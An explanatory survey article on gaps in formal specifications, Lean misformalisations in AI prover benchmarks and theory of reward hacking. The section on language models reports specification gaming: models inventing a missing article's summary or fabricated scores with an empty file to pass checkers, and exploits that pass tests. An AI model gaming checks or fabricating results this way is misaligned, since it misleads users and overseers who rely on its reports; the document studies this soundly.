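# Underspecified specifications and how they are exploited in formal reasoning systems

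## What does a formal specification say, and what can it leave open?

A formal specification is a statement of what an object must satisfy, written in a language with exact rules of meaning. The object may be a program, a mathematical proof, a machine controller or a software agent. Because the language is exact, a computer can check the object against the specification. The check can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Engineers have applied this method to processor arithmetic, cryptographic libraries, operating systems and compilers, and mathematicians apply it to theorems.

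The check compares the object with the text of the specification, not with the author's *intent*, which is what the author wanted. A specification has a *gap* where it permits something that the intent does not, and an object in the gap still passes the check. Gaps matter most when a person or program searches the permitted options for the one that takes the least effort or scores best, because nothing in the specification keeps the search near the option the author had in mind.

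### Specifications as sets

Surfing Complexity's *Formal specs as sets of behaviors* (2025), an introduction for programmers, defines a specification as the set of all correct behaviours. A *behaviour* is any sequence of calls and answers, right or wrong, and it satisfies the specification if it is in the set. For example, a counter might have three operations: `inc` adds one, `get` returns the current value and `reset` puts it back to zero. Three calls of `inc` followed by a `get` that returns 3 make a correct behaviour, while one call of `inc` followed by a `get` that returns 4 makes an incorrect one.

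The set is usually infinite, so a specification gives rules that generate its members instead of listing them. In TLA+, a language for describing systems that run and interact over time, the author writes a condition on the starting state and a condition on each step. The set contains every sequence of states that starts in a permitted state and proceeds by permitted steps.

⟦S⟧ denotes the set of behaviours that a specification S permits, and ⟦P⟧ denotes the set that a program P can produce. The program satisfies the specification when ⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, meaning that S permits everything P can do. Similarly, a specification T *refines* S when ⟦T⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, or in logical terms when T implies S. Developers use refinement to turn an abstract description into running code in stages. Inclusion is transitive, so the final program satisfies the original specification. Gaps in the original specification can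 also persist through these stages, since a valid refinement step may discard every behaviour the author wanted and keep one that the author never considered.

Let I be the set of behaviours the author would accept. S is *too weak* when ⟦S⟧ contains something outside I, and *too strong* when it omits something inside I. S can be both at once. Sensible requirements are often much weaker than they look. Surfing Complexity gives the example "`get` never returns a negative number", which is true of every correct counter but also of one that returns 5 when new and 3 after an increment. No tool can compute the difference between ⟦S⟧ and I, because most of I has never been written down.

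Logic has an older version of the same idea. *Axioms* are sentences that a theory assumes, and a *model* of the axioms is any mathematical structure in which all of them are true. *Protective Interface Specifications* (Leavens and Wing, 1998) gives the example of a constant `bufSize` with the single axiom 0 < `bufSize` ≤ 1024. Any whole number from 1 to 1024 can be its value, and each choice gives a different model. A statement follows from the axioms only if it is true in all the models, so `bufSize` < 4096 follows and `bufSize` = 512 does not. Even the usual axioms of arithmetic have unintended models.

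### Contracts, theorems and the tools that check them

Most specifications of single procedures consist of a *precondition*, which the program may assume about its input, and a *postcondition*, which it must guarantee about its output. A function f satisfies the specification if, for every input x, Pre(x) implies Post(x, f(x)). When the precondition is false, the implication holds whatever f does. Adding an assumption to the precondition therefore weakens the specification, which is easy to forget when the assumption sounds reasonable.

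Leavens and Wing illustrate this with a procedure that must return the factorial of x, provided x is not too big. The factorial of −1 is undefined, so the contract appears to require an integer for that input without specifying which one. Adding "x is nonnegative" to the precondition fixes this. The procedure may then do anything when x is −1, and the caller becomes responsible for avoiding that input.

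A *verifier*, such as Dafny or Verus, turns a program and its contract into a logical claim that an automatic solver tries to prove. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), lets people or AI systems state theorems and write proofs, which it then checks. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean constructs explicit proofs and passes them to a small trusted *kernel*, which accepts or rejects them.

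In a proof assistant, the theorem statement is the specification, and any proof the kernel accepts satisfies it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, stresses that the kernel checks only that a proof proves the formal statement, not that the statement matches the intended problem. A mismatch between the two, called a *misformalisation*, is a common fault in the problems given to AI provers.

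### Sorting a list

A specification for sorting can seem complete and still allow wrong programs. A first attempt might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this, since an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order. So does a program that overwrites an array with 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is the example in the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*. The same specification still appears in *The Specification Spectrum* (2026), an essay on reducing guesswork in AI-written code. The essay recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs, but its sample test for a sorting function only compares neighbouring items in the result, so a function that always returned the empty list would pass every time.

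The usual fix is to also require that *the output is a permutation of the input*, meaning it has the same items, each the same number of times, in any order. The empty-list program then fails on every non-empty input. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter written for Rocq, defines a correct sorting algorithm by these two conditions. For plain numbers, this definition allows only one output for each input, because a list of numbers has only one ascending arrangement.

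A sorting specification that requires only that the output be in ascending order and a permutation of the input can allow more than one output for records. Suppose a program sorts customer orders by city, and two orders come from Leeds. Either may come first. If the orders were already sorted by date, the user may well expect the Leeds orders to stay that way, but the specification does not require the sort to be *stable*, meaning that it preserves the original order of items with equal keys. It does not limit running time either. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds a sorted one satisfies the specification, though twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

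### Five defects

Leaving something open is one of several things that can be wrong with a specification, and the remedies differ.

| Defect | Example | Trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "The output is in ascending order." | The contents of the output remain open. |
| Ambiguous | "Return the names in order." | Alphabetical order and order of arrival are both fair readings. |
| Vacuous | "If the list has fewer than zero items, the output is in ascending order." | The condition is never true, so every program passes. |
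| Inconsistent | "The output is empty and has as many items as the input." | No program can comply when the input has items in it. |
| Wrong | "The output is in descending order", from an author who wanted ascending. | The statement is clear and achievable, and asks for something else. |

A fully formal statement has one meaning, so any ambiguity comes from the informal sentence behind it or from a reader who takes a symbol to mean something other than its definition. An inconsistent postcondition is relatively harmless, because nobody can deliver a program that meets it, so the fault comes to light. Inconsistent axioms are much more dangerous, because a contradiction implies every claim. Suppose the axioms imply both P and not-P, and let Q be any claim. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true; since P is also false, Q must be true. Every program then provably meets every specification, and the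 checker reports success.

An author can produce such a contradiction by not thinking about a case. Leavens and Wing define a function on the integers by the rule zero(k) = 0 if k = 0, and otherwise the smaller of k and zero(k − 1). For k ≥ 0 it always gives 0. The rule also applies to negative inputs, which the author may believe are left open. It requires zero(−1) to be at most −1, −2, −3 and so on without end, and no integer is that small. The recursive rule for factorials, fact(i) = i · fact(i − 1) except at i = 0, also covers negative inputs but happens to be consistent. It forces fact(−1) = −fact(−2), which nobody intended, but setting fact to 0 on all negative numbers satisfies every such equation. Stating the recursive rule only for positive numbers fixes both definitions.

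### Functions that always return something

These examples depend on a convention in Lean and many other systems that every function is *total*, meaning it returns a value for every input of the right type. Mathematicians call 1/0 undefined, but Lean's standard mathematical library defines it as 0. According to Lean's reference manual, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) is truncated at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Lean users call such results *junk values*.

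Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, notes that setting x/0 = 0 lets many laws hold without conditions, among them (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, although x/x = 1 still requires x to be nonzero. A division function can instead require a proof that the denominator is nonzero. Earlier versions of Lean worked this way, but *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) reports that the attached proofs caused trouble when one expression had to replace another. Special logics with a notion of "defined" are another alternative, but Paulson observes that they never caught on.

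The convention also does not let anyone prove falsehoods about ordinary mathematics. A theorem whose statement does not involve division is safe even if its proof divides by zero, because the odd division operator appears only in the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is stated with addition, powers and inequality, none of which has junk values on the natural numbers.

The risk lies in statements that do contain such operations. "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in a textbook but true in Lean, where 1/0 = 0. "For all natural numbers a and b, (a − b) + b = a" looks like school algebra but is false in Lean, since a = 2 and b = 3 give 0 + 3. A theorem about natural numbers that begins "if a − b < 0" is vacuous, because the condition is never true. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 = 0 and the inequality (1/2) · n ≤ k holds trivially for every n and k. *FormalRx*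 (2026), which classifies errors in the automatic translation of mathematics into Lean, gives truncation a separate category and warns that it is easy to overlook inside an absolute value. For example, |2 − 3| equals 0 with natural-number subtraction.

A junk value can also narrow a theorem without making it trivial or false. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) describe a lemma in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* with the hypothesis that one space has smaller dimension than another. The Lean function they first used returns 0 as the dimension of every infinite-dimensional space, so the hypothesis failed whenever the larger space was infinite-dimensional, a case the lemma was meant to cover.

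Lean's users disagree about how natural junk values are. In an online exchange between Hanson, Brasca and Voss (2026), Brasca argued that mathematics has no such thing as "being undefined", since a function has a value everywhere on its domain. Hanson replied that mathematicians constantly speak of undefined quantities. Hanson's point is more useful to people reading a specification, because they bring that habit to the formula. Part of the case for junk values is that they spare people tedious proofs. Clason and colleagues, who have AI agents write their proofs, now add hypotheses that rule out junk values and accept that the proofs will be longer.

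### Openness by design

A specification can also give 1/0 a value without fixing which one. Gries and Schneider (1995), in *Avoiding the undefined by underspecification*, looked for the simplest way to handle partial functions in logic and concluded that this one is preferable. Every function remains total and the ordinary rules of logic still apply, but no axiom fixes the values outside the intended domain. The claim 1/0 = 0 is then neither provable nor refutable, so no theorem can depend on it. Some odd statements are still provable, such as 1/0 = 1/0. Paulson notes that under a similar treatment of descriptions, "the natural number less than 0" equals "the smallest even prime greater than 2", because nothing fits either description.

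Underspecification is also useful outside division. Ji and Xu argue in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* that a specification of sorting should be complete enough to capture what sorting means and abstract enough to allow both quicksort and mergesort. In their view, a specification that merely repeats the code has little value and makes every later change take more work. Underspecification also protects the people who rely on a component. If a procedure's contract promises only *some* element of a set, nobody can write a proof that depends on which element the current version returns, so maintainers can replace the algorithm without breaking users' proofs.

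A TLA+ specification of the usual form always permits steps in which none of its variables change, as a chapter in *Software Specification Methods* (2006) explains. A clock that shows hours and minutes can therefore refine the specification of a clock that shows only hours, because the hour specification permits the fifty-nine out of sixty minute changes that leave the hour the same.

Leavens and Wing give a precise test for whether a specification leaves a term open. They add to the axioms a second copy in which every defined symbol has a new name, so that `fact` becomes `fact′`. A term is *completely defined* if the two sets of axioms together prove that its two versions are equal. The term `fact(27)` is completely defined, but `fact(−1)` and `bufSize` are not, although the claim `bufSize` < 4096 is.

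The test shows what a specification leaves open, but not whether the author meant to leave it open. Leavens and Wing note that in logics of this family, an intentionally loose definition looks the same as one that merely avoids an undefined case. Program verifiers have the same limitation. Ji and Xu describe a function that should add one to each item of a list, where the postcondition requires every item in the result to be one greater than its counterpart in the input. A version that also deletes the last item passes verification, just as mergesort passes in place of quicksort.

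## Why does optimisation find the gaps?

A gap can remain in a specification for years without causing trouble. Programmers who write a sorting function know what sorting is for, so they don't return the empty list even where the specification permits it. An automatic search has only the specification and a score for ranking options. Unintended options often score well because leaving out part of the work saves code and time.

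### Selection by cost

Suppose that 1,000 programs satisfy a specification and only the 10 shortest are unintended. Picking a program at random gives an unintended one 1% of the time, while searching for the shortest gives one every time.

Weaker searches fall in between. If a search draws k programs at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the shortest, it returns an unintended program whenever the sample contains one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 10% for 10 draws, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A specification that held up in a small trial can therefore fail most of the time when the same search runs for longer.

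This result depends on the unintended programs being shorter than the intended ones. If the 10 unintended programs were the longest, the same search would never choose one and would be safer than a random pick. In practice, unintended programs are often shorter. For example, a program that returns the empty list is shorter and faster than any program that sorts.

*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes exploits in GSO, a benchmark that scores language models on speeding up code that must still pass correctness tests. An automatic detector, which its developers tuned by checking hundreds of cases by hand, classified 30% of the models' solutions as exploits. Many of these failed the tests, but 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed.

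An *optimiser* in this sense selects whichever program scores best on its objective, whether or not the author intended it. An *adversary* wants the unintended result and will accept a worse score to get it. Suppose the only unintended program among the 1,000 contains a back door and is the longest. A search for the shortest program will never pick it, but an adversary who supplies the program always will. Making the intended program score best therefore defends only against optimisers.

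*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises research on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target. According to the paper, the studies agree that the distance between measure and goal grows with optimisation pressure and comes from the measure, whatever the optimiser intends. The 1,000 programs are consistent with this finding. An adversary's intent does matter, because it determines which gap the adversary looks for.

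### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Theorists have studied these effects mainly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each state of the environment. A *policy* π is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions, and its value J(π) is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. The designer has a true reward function in mind but optimises a *proxy*, the one they managed to write down.

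Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and changing the policy in a way that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward. This holds trivially if one function gives every policy the same value, and also if both rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues asked whether there are other cases.

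Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability ½ and otherwise doing nothing scores ½ on the proxy and is worth ½ to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy and the owner rank these two options in opposite orders.

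Theorem 1 generalises this. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and sets of policies that contain an *open set*, which roughly means that every action probability can vary a little in any direction. On such a set, any two non-trivial, unhackable reward functions rank all policies identically. This is because J is a weighted sum of a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, and the weights are the corresponding rewards. Unless two such sums increase in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, because that set also contains an open set.

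According to Theorem 2, however, every reward function on a finite set of policies has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the visit counts do not all lie on a single line. If they do, any two non-trivial reward functions rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders. Even with this correction, the theorem establishes only that an unhackable proxy exists, and the proxy a designer chooses may be hackable.

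A pass/fail specification fits this framework awkwardly. Let a program's proxy value be 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, and let its true value be 1 if the author would accept it and 0 otherwise. Suppose every acceptable program passes, but some unacceptable ones do too. A reversal would require an acceptable program that fails, and there are none. The proxy and true values are therefore unhackable over any set of fixed programs, however many unacceptable programs pass. Randomly mixing programs makes a reversal possible in theory, but a verifier does not accept a program that meets its contract only some of the time.

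This should not reassure the author, because the definition of hackability ignores ties. A pass/fail check ranks all passing programs equally, whether intended or not, so something else has to break the tie. In the example of the 1,000 programs, length breaks it, and a score that combines passing with shortness ranks unintended programs above intended ones. A specification that is both too weak and too strong needs no tie-break, because it accepts at least one unintended program and rejects at least one intended one.

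Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and that their definition counts reversals that no realistic search would encounter. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot tell from hackability alone whether the resulting policy is good, bad or disastrous. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the best one under the proxy and a reference policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under fairly general conditions, that as selection by a proxy becomes stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A designer may therefore see steady improvement up to a threshold and decline after it.

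*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Theorem 1 to systems that plan with a slightly wrong model of their environment, and gives a version with a tolerance. For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are off by at most 1% in total, and the planning horizon is at most about 11 steps. Then one policy cannot be better than another by more than 1 unit of reward under the model but worse by more than 1 unit in reality.

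### Attributes that the objective omits

A reversal may be slight, so hackability does not determine how much damage optimisation can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that under some conditions the damage has no limit. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the user's utility U increases with each of them. A resource constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. The proxy includes fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes.

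If optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not have been final.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which both start at 3, while the other two start at 6.4. Utility is then 18.8. As the optimiser shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1 if diversity and well-being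 reach zero.

That loss is limited because the example, as worked here, stops at zero. The main theorem, which covers unlimited loss, needs two conditions. First, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be *compact*, which here means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u. Diminishing returns typically make these sets compact. Without them, the conclusion can fail. For example, if utility is x + y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 10, an optimiser can raise x without limit and lower y by the same amount while utility stays at 10.

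The theorem also requires a proxy that always rewards a further increase. A pass/fail specification does not, because a program that already passes cannot score higher. A search that also minimises length or running time does reward further improvement, but neither quantity can fall below zero, so unlimited loss does not follow. The weaker point about final states still applies by analogy. If a search minimises running time and the specification omits memory use, the search will use more memory wherever that makes the program faster.

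*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion from different assumptions. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. Wang and Huang prove that even if the agent partly cares about the unevaluated aspects, it gives them no more effort than the designer would want, and usually less. For example, when two aspects matter equally and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split is 50–50. An agent that gives the unevaluated aspect half the weight of the other chooses 80–20, which lowers total quality by about 5%. Much of this result is built into the assumption that evaluation adds weight only to what it covers. The model still usefully shows that neglect can be mild and persistent without any dramatic exploit.

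### Refinement and secrecy

In all these cases, we can identify an option that is worse than another. Secrecy is harder to specify because no single output is a leak by itself. Let h be a secret bit, and let the specification be "output any bit". It permits four combinations of secret and output: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A program that outputs h produces only (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are both permitted, so it is a valid refinement. But anyone who sees its output learns the secret.

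The specification looked safe because either output was compatible with either secret. This compatibility is a property of the whole set of behaviours, and removing some of them can destroy it. "The output is never 2" is a property of each behaviour separately, so it survives refinement. Computer scientists call the loss of secrecy the *refinement paradox*. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits a 1989 work by Jacob as one of the first to show it.

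*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) demonstrates the effect in B, a method built around refinement, and in Coq, and suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement. Refinement preserves the properties in a specification, and secrecy is not among them here. There is still a practical danger that a developer will prove the abstract design secure and assume that the proof covers the code. An optimiser might leak the bit by accident, since outputting h takes about as little computation as outputting a constant, while an adversary who writes the program would choose h on purpose.

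One repair is to specify how the free choice must be made. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) replaces it with a coin toss, so that the output is 0 with probability ½ whatever h is. A program that copies h outputs 0 with certainty when h is 0, so it no longer satisfies the specification. Another repair is to forbid free choices that an outsider could observe. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) does this and cites verified systems such as the operating-system kernel seL4 as evidence that the restriction is workable. The restriction removes some of the freedom that makes underspecification useful to maintainers. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2005) instead changes the definition of refinement so that the visible part of an implementation may reveal no more about the hidden part than the specification would.

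### How often language models exploit task specifications

Recent measurements of optimisation against weak specifications come mostly from language models. The tasks are usually written in English and checked by tests or short scripts, so the results apply only indirectly to formal specifications. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend.

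| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the rating link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a different product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
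| Coding, easy and hard (two settings) | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

The data-entry setting comes closest to a weak postcondition. A script checks that the results file has three entries and that each answer is text of 200 to 500 characters. One of the three articles to summarise is an empty file. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then made up a summary of the missing article, and the summary passed the check.

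Every leading model tested exploited its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose by between 32% and 170% in all four pairs, so a rate of 10% would become 13% to 27%. Averaged across models, the relative increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, possibly because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

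More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison exploited more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Telling models what to do with an impossible task brought the data-entry rate below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Explicitly forbidding the exploit also reduced rates for all models except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. However, an author who has not noticed a gap in a specification cannot explicitly forbid models from exploiting it.

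*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured 13 models on longer tasks that could also be solved honestly, and found much lower rates of exploitation, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One checker required a report with three numerical scores and a file containing a trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, invented plausible scores and submitted an empty file. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but had less reinforcement learning, exploited only 0.6% of the time. The samples are small. If every task in a chain counts separately, each model attempted 180 tasks, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate corresponds to 25 exploits and DeepSeek-V3's to 1.

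The two DeepSeek models differ in all their training after the base model, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Together with the four pairs, the comparison is still strong evidence that reinforcement learning raises exploit rates. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, likewise found that as training went on, a model's behaviour depended increasingly on what it believed its grader rewarded. The absolute rates are less informative, because they vary with how tempting each task is and because newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

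## What happens when an AI prover is given a badly stated theorem?

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so an AI prover given a misformalised conjecture works on the misformalised version. The mistake may make that version easy to prove or refute. It may also leave the difficulty about the same, in which case a correct proof gives no hint that anything is wrong.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) documents many such mistakes. It describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, maintained by Google DeepMind. The collection contains 1,642 open research problems, 2,923 solved problems, and 2,994 supporting statements such as textbook results and tests of definitions. Open problems are especially easy to misstate, because people often discover a missing condition only when they try to write the proof.

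### Six types of misformalisation

Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 misformalisations. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them into three levels by where the error arose. At the *translation* level, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, but the Lean version did not match it. At the *underspecified* level, the informal statement was accurate but lacked detail. At the *source* level, the informal statement was not what its author intended.

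| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the formula in an unexpected way, for example because of a misplaced bracket. | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | A type or operation behaves unexpectedly in Lean, as when subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The Lean version drops a hypothesis or uses the wrong quantifier or connective. | 140 |
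| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on something that experts take for granted. | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as authors repeated it, usually through typos. | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The original text contains a real error. | 1 |

Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 corrections, or 87%. Their share of all errors may be lower, since the corrections include only errors that someone found. A Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing the subject, but finding an error in the source takes knowledge of the mathematics and its literature.

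A definition of polynomials with odd coefficients shows how a semantic error arises. The first version required

`∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`

which means that for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and the coefficients beyond its degree are 0. The polynomial 1 + x + x² therefore fails at i = 3, because 0 is even. Every other polynomial fails in the same way, so any theorem beginning "if f has odd coefficients" was vacuous. The corrected line is

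`∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)`

which stops at the degree of f.

Another semantic error was in the Lean definition of *polynomial growth* for groups, which are sets with an operation somewhat like addition. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable within n steps from a finite set of generators is at most C · nᵈ for some constants C and d. The Lean definition required this bound for all n, including 0. One element is reachable in zero steps, but C · 0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0, so d had to be 0. The number of reachable elements could then never exceed C, which is true only of finite groups. The definition therefore excluded the integers, even though only 2n + 1 of them lie within n steps of 0. Replacing "for all n" with "for all n > 0" fixed it.

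Misrepresentation, the most common type, often involves the order of quantifiers. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph that meets several conditions, one of which is that it needs k colours to give neighbouring vertices different colours. The Lean version fixed the vertex set V before asking for a graph, so it required such a graph on every V, including sets with a single vertex, on which no graph needs four colours. The corrected version asks for a vertex set and a graph on it together.

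The fourth example comes from a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. In this problem, A and B are sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. Green asks whether some sum a + b, with a from A and b from B, must be composite (a product of smaller numbers). The Lean version covered every N ≥ 1, which made the answer trivially "no". For N = 1, both sets can be {1}, and their only sum is 2, which is prime. Green meant the question for sufficiently large N but did not say so, because number theorists would assume it.

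### How common are faulty statements?

*Formal Conjectures* also reports an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from those that were not open problems. Fourteen did not match their informal source. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four could not be proved as written, so no prover could score above 96% on the set. The other three weakened the intended claim, and at most two of those had a trivial shortcut. The weakened statements can therefore have raised the best score on the set, 68% by Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean, by at most three percentage points.

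The 14% is a lower bound, and the rate among open conjectures could well be higher. Half of the sample was solved research problems, and the other half was tests, textbook results and basic facts about definitions. Nearly all the tests and basic facts in the collection have proofs, which would have exposed many errors of the kind that can go unnoticed in an open conjecture, since it has no proof.

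Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched more widely but less deeply, running automatic checkers over 10,318 problems from 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checkers produced 4,833 findings. Many were warnings about operations that can return junk values, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Some of these warnings are false alarms, because a checker issued one whenever it could not prove the operation safe.

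Mechanical checks confirmed a smaller group of 398 findings, for example by producing a counterexample or proving that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these (199) are uses of unproved axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and 79 are counterexamples. Neither total is an error rate, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems and one problem can trigger several findings.

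Some of the faults they describe were already in the source. A ProverBench problem gives x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, as the general solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in integers. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 solve the equation and give u = 2, which fits the correct formula with n = 1 but not the printed one for any n. The Lean version also omitted the definition of u, so u could be any integer.

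A problem in the benchmark CombiBench assumed that N was the smallest period of a sequence, which the Lean version expressed as "no N′ < N is a period". Every sequence has period 0 under the definition used, so no positive N met the condition and the theorem was vacuous.

A difference from the source can also be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the hypothesis that a space V is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The exercise asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of a linear map only at 0 and whose image under the map is the map's whole range. Such a subspace exists in every dimension. The axiom of choice, which Lean's library accepts, guarantees that the null space has a complement, and that complement serves as U. Omitting a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, which is a problem only if the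 stronger statement is false or harder to prove than the author intended.

Faults in theorem statements can raise or lower a benchmark score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements with confirmed faults, before and after correction. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. An overall score can hide both effects because they partly cancel.

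### Three Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. They have become a popular target for AI provers. Several of the early successes led to arguments over which question the prover had answered.

In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover made by Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion opened by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone familiar with the Erdős problems to confirm that the Lean statement was correct. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. However, Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had proved the easier one. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and the easier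 one in two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997.

The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. In the easier version, each base also supplies its zeroth power, 1, so the available numbers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, .... Each is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, so every whole number can be written as such a sum.

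The same argument works for any bases that meet the condition. If the next power in the list is x, the earlier powers of d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these amounts over all the bases gives at least x − 1. The harder version excludes the 1s, so the argument fails at the first step, because no sum equals 1 or 2. That version concerns only sufficiently large numbers, and Aristotle's proof does not appear to help with it.

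According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement also contained an unintended hypothesis at first. It could have made the theorem weaker than even the easier version of the problem, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the proof also covers the statement without it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this episode as an AI exploiting a misformalisation weaker than Erdős intended. Bloom's account is more precise, because Aristotle proved a version that Erdős had published. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but called this speculation. He took the absence of the easy solution from the 1996 paper as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

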